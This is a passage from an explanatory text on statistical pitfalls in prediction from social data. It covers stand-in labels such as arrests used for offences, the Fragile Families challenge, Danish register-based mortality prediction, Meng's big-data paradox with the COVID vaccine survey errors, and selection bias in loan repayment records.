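The new label is still a stand-in, because a record of chronic conditions contains only illnesses a doctor has diagnosed, and people with less access to care probably have more undiagnosed ones. The improvement came from someone who knew how the billing records arise, and finding out how much bias remains might take similar knowledge.

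### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Adding an input usually does little harm if the label is correct and there are plenty of examples, because the model can learn to ignore it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding an input often does harm when the model is trained on a stand-in target. Their rule is to leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, its correlation with the stand-in has the opposite sign from its correlation with the true outcome.

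Suppose two people have each been arrested four times, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since the police there catch a larger share of offences. But they are also more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests as a substitute for offences therefore raises the person's score for living there, when it should lower it.

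A small calculation shows the effect. Let b be how much a person offends and n how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood, and suppose that the two are independent and vary equally. Past arrests are b + n + e, where e is chance and also varies equally. Future arrests are b + n. The best linear prediction of future arrests from past arrests alone is proportional to b + n + e. If the model also knows n, its best prediction is half of

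(past arrests + n) = b + 2n + e.

| Inputs | Correlation with future arrests | Correlation with offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The second model does better on the ordinary test set but is worse at predicting offending, which is what the court wants to know. These correlations describe an unlimited dataset, so more records would not change them. The neighbourhood is useful information, since a model trained on true offending would subtract n instead of adding it, and its correlation with offending would be 0.71. But researchers rarely have records of offences that led to no arrest.

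The same thing happened with health data. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) reports that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128. The model with fewer inputs repeatedly found more patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients in the programme. However, choosing which 22 inputs to drop requires some data on the true outcome or a good theory of how the stand-in differs from it.

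### Life outcomes that records barely predict

Even when the label is the right one, the data sometimes don't determine it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000.

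The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables on each, from the child's birth to the age of nine. The teams also received outcomes at the age of 15 for half of the families. They had to predict those outcomes for the others, including the child's school grades, whether the family had suffered material hardship and whether it had lost its home through eviction. The score was

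R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for family i and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores about 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every family, since √0.8 is about 0.89. With a score of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller. A simple regression on four variables chosen by researchers who knew the field did almost as well as the best entries.

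The teams used many different methods, but their errors depended much more on the family than on the method. It is therefore unlikely that all 160 teams overlooked a better algorithm. The remaining explanations are that a few thousand families are too few to learn from nearly 13,000 variables, or that the variables lack the information needed to predict the outcomes.

#### Interviews with forty families

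*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations by splitting the expected squared error into two parts, as in the café example. One part comes from learning, and data on more families or a better inductive bias can reduce it. The other comes from differences between families with identical records, which only better or additional measurements can reduce.

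To find out why families with identical records had different outcomes, the team interviewed 40 families from the study. They found important events after the last measurement, facts the survey didn't cover and facts it recorded imprecisely. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Forty interviews can show that these causes exist, but not how much of the error each explains.

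#### Records of whole populations

Registers cover far more people than surveys do. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used Danish records on about six million people. They arranged each person's diagnoses, jobs, incomes and changes of address in date order, like words in a sentence, and trained a transformer on the sequences. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. The model scored about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, clearly better than the standard methods they tried.

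This is consistent with the Fragile Families result. The two scores use different scales, and a diagnosis of a serious disease predicts a person's chance of dying better than a survey at age nine predicts school grades at 15. The study suggests that detailed records of many people can help prediction, but its predictions were still far from certain.

In PreFer, a Dutch competition, teams predict who will have a child within three years, using either a survey with thousands of questions or registers that cover the whole population but contain fewer kinds of information. This design separates the number of people in a dataset from the number of questions about each person. Even a register has a limit that web text lacks for most purposes, because a developer who has already used data on every resident of Denmark can't add more residents.

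A weak predictor can still help a city estimate how many families will need assistance next year, since many individual errors cancel out. But it is a poor basis for decisions about particular families, and equally accurate models are likely to disagree about many of those families.

### When millions of answers are worth a few hundred

Registers at least include nearly everyone, whereas most social data come from people who happened to answer, post or click. Hullman and colleagues mention a "big data paradox", in which overconfidence grows with the size of such a sample. The term comes from Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data* (2018), which gives an exact formula for the error.

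Consider a population in which each person has an answer Y. Let R be 1 for people who are in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share of the population in the sample. The average of Y in the sample is the population average of R·Y divided by f. Subtracting the population average of Y gives

error = Cov(R, Y)/f.

The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). If ρ is the correlation between R and Y, and σ is the standard deviation of Y, then Cov(R, Y) = ρσ√(f(1 − f)), and so

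error = ρ · σ · √((1 − f)/f).

The average squared error of a simple random sample of n people from a large population is σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for n gives the effective sample size,

n ≈ f / ((1 − f)·ρ²).

Suppose that 2.3 million people out of 230 million answer an opinion poll, so f is 1%, and that ρ is 0.005. The effective sample size is then about 0.0101/0.000025, or 400.

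Even a correlation of 0.005 between people's opinions and whether they answer a poll can produce a substantial error. If half the population supports a proposal, this correlation means that 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents answer. Supporters then make up 1.05/(1.05 + 0.95) = 52.5% of the answers, an error of 2.5 percentage points. With 2.3 million answers, the usual formula, which assumes a random sample, would give a margin of error of less than 0.1 points, so the pollster would be almost certain of a wrong figure.

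Collecting more answers in the same way may not help. If ten times as many people on both sides respond, raising the response rates to 10.5% and 9.5%, supporters still make up 52.5% of the answers. The correlation rises to about 0.017, and the effective sample size of the 23 million answers is still 400.

In real surveys, researchers seldom know ρ, because calculating it requires the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later published counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with these counts.

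| Survey | Approximate size | Overestimate of adults with at least one dose, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | A few percentage points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. It used a panel that recruited people at random and gave internet access to those without it. At its worst, the largest survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people. An error of 17 points makes this plausible, because σ is about 0.5 for a yes/no answer and 0.5²/0.17² is about 9.

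The CDC's counts also contain errors, but Bradley and colleagues found that plausible errors in them could not explain the gap. Researchers behind the Facebook survey replied that they had designed it mainly to track changes and compare places, which a constant error would not affect. That is a fair defence of many uses of the survey, but here the error grew during the spring, so it distorted the trend too.

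#### What this means for a trained model

Meng's formula is about averages, whereas a model predicts a value for each input. An unbalanced sample does less harm if a person's chance of being in it depends only on facts that the model has as inputs. For example, if a survey contains too many graduates, a model that has education as an input can still learn to predict correctly for both graduates and non-graduates, given enough examples of each. If a small group has too few examples, more data can fix the shortage.

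The error remains if, among people with the same inputs, those with one label are more likely to be in the data than those with the other. This can happen even if the bank replaces its officers' decisions with repayment records, because it has those records only for applicants it accepted. Suppose that 60% of applicants with a certain income and credit history would repay. The officers accepted the better half, based on things they noticed in interviews but never wrote down. Of those accepted, 80% repaid, but only 40% of the others would have. A network trained on a million such loans will predict an 80% chance of repayment for every new applicant with the same income and credit history, including the half that the officers would have refused.

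The bank could lend to 400 of these applicants chosen at random. If 60% of them repay, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to show that 80% is wrong. The bank would lose money on some loans that its officers would have refused, and it would have to repeat the test for other kinds of applicant.
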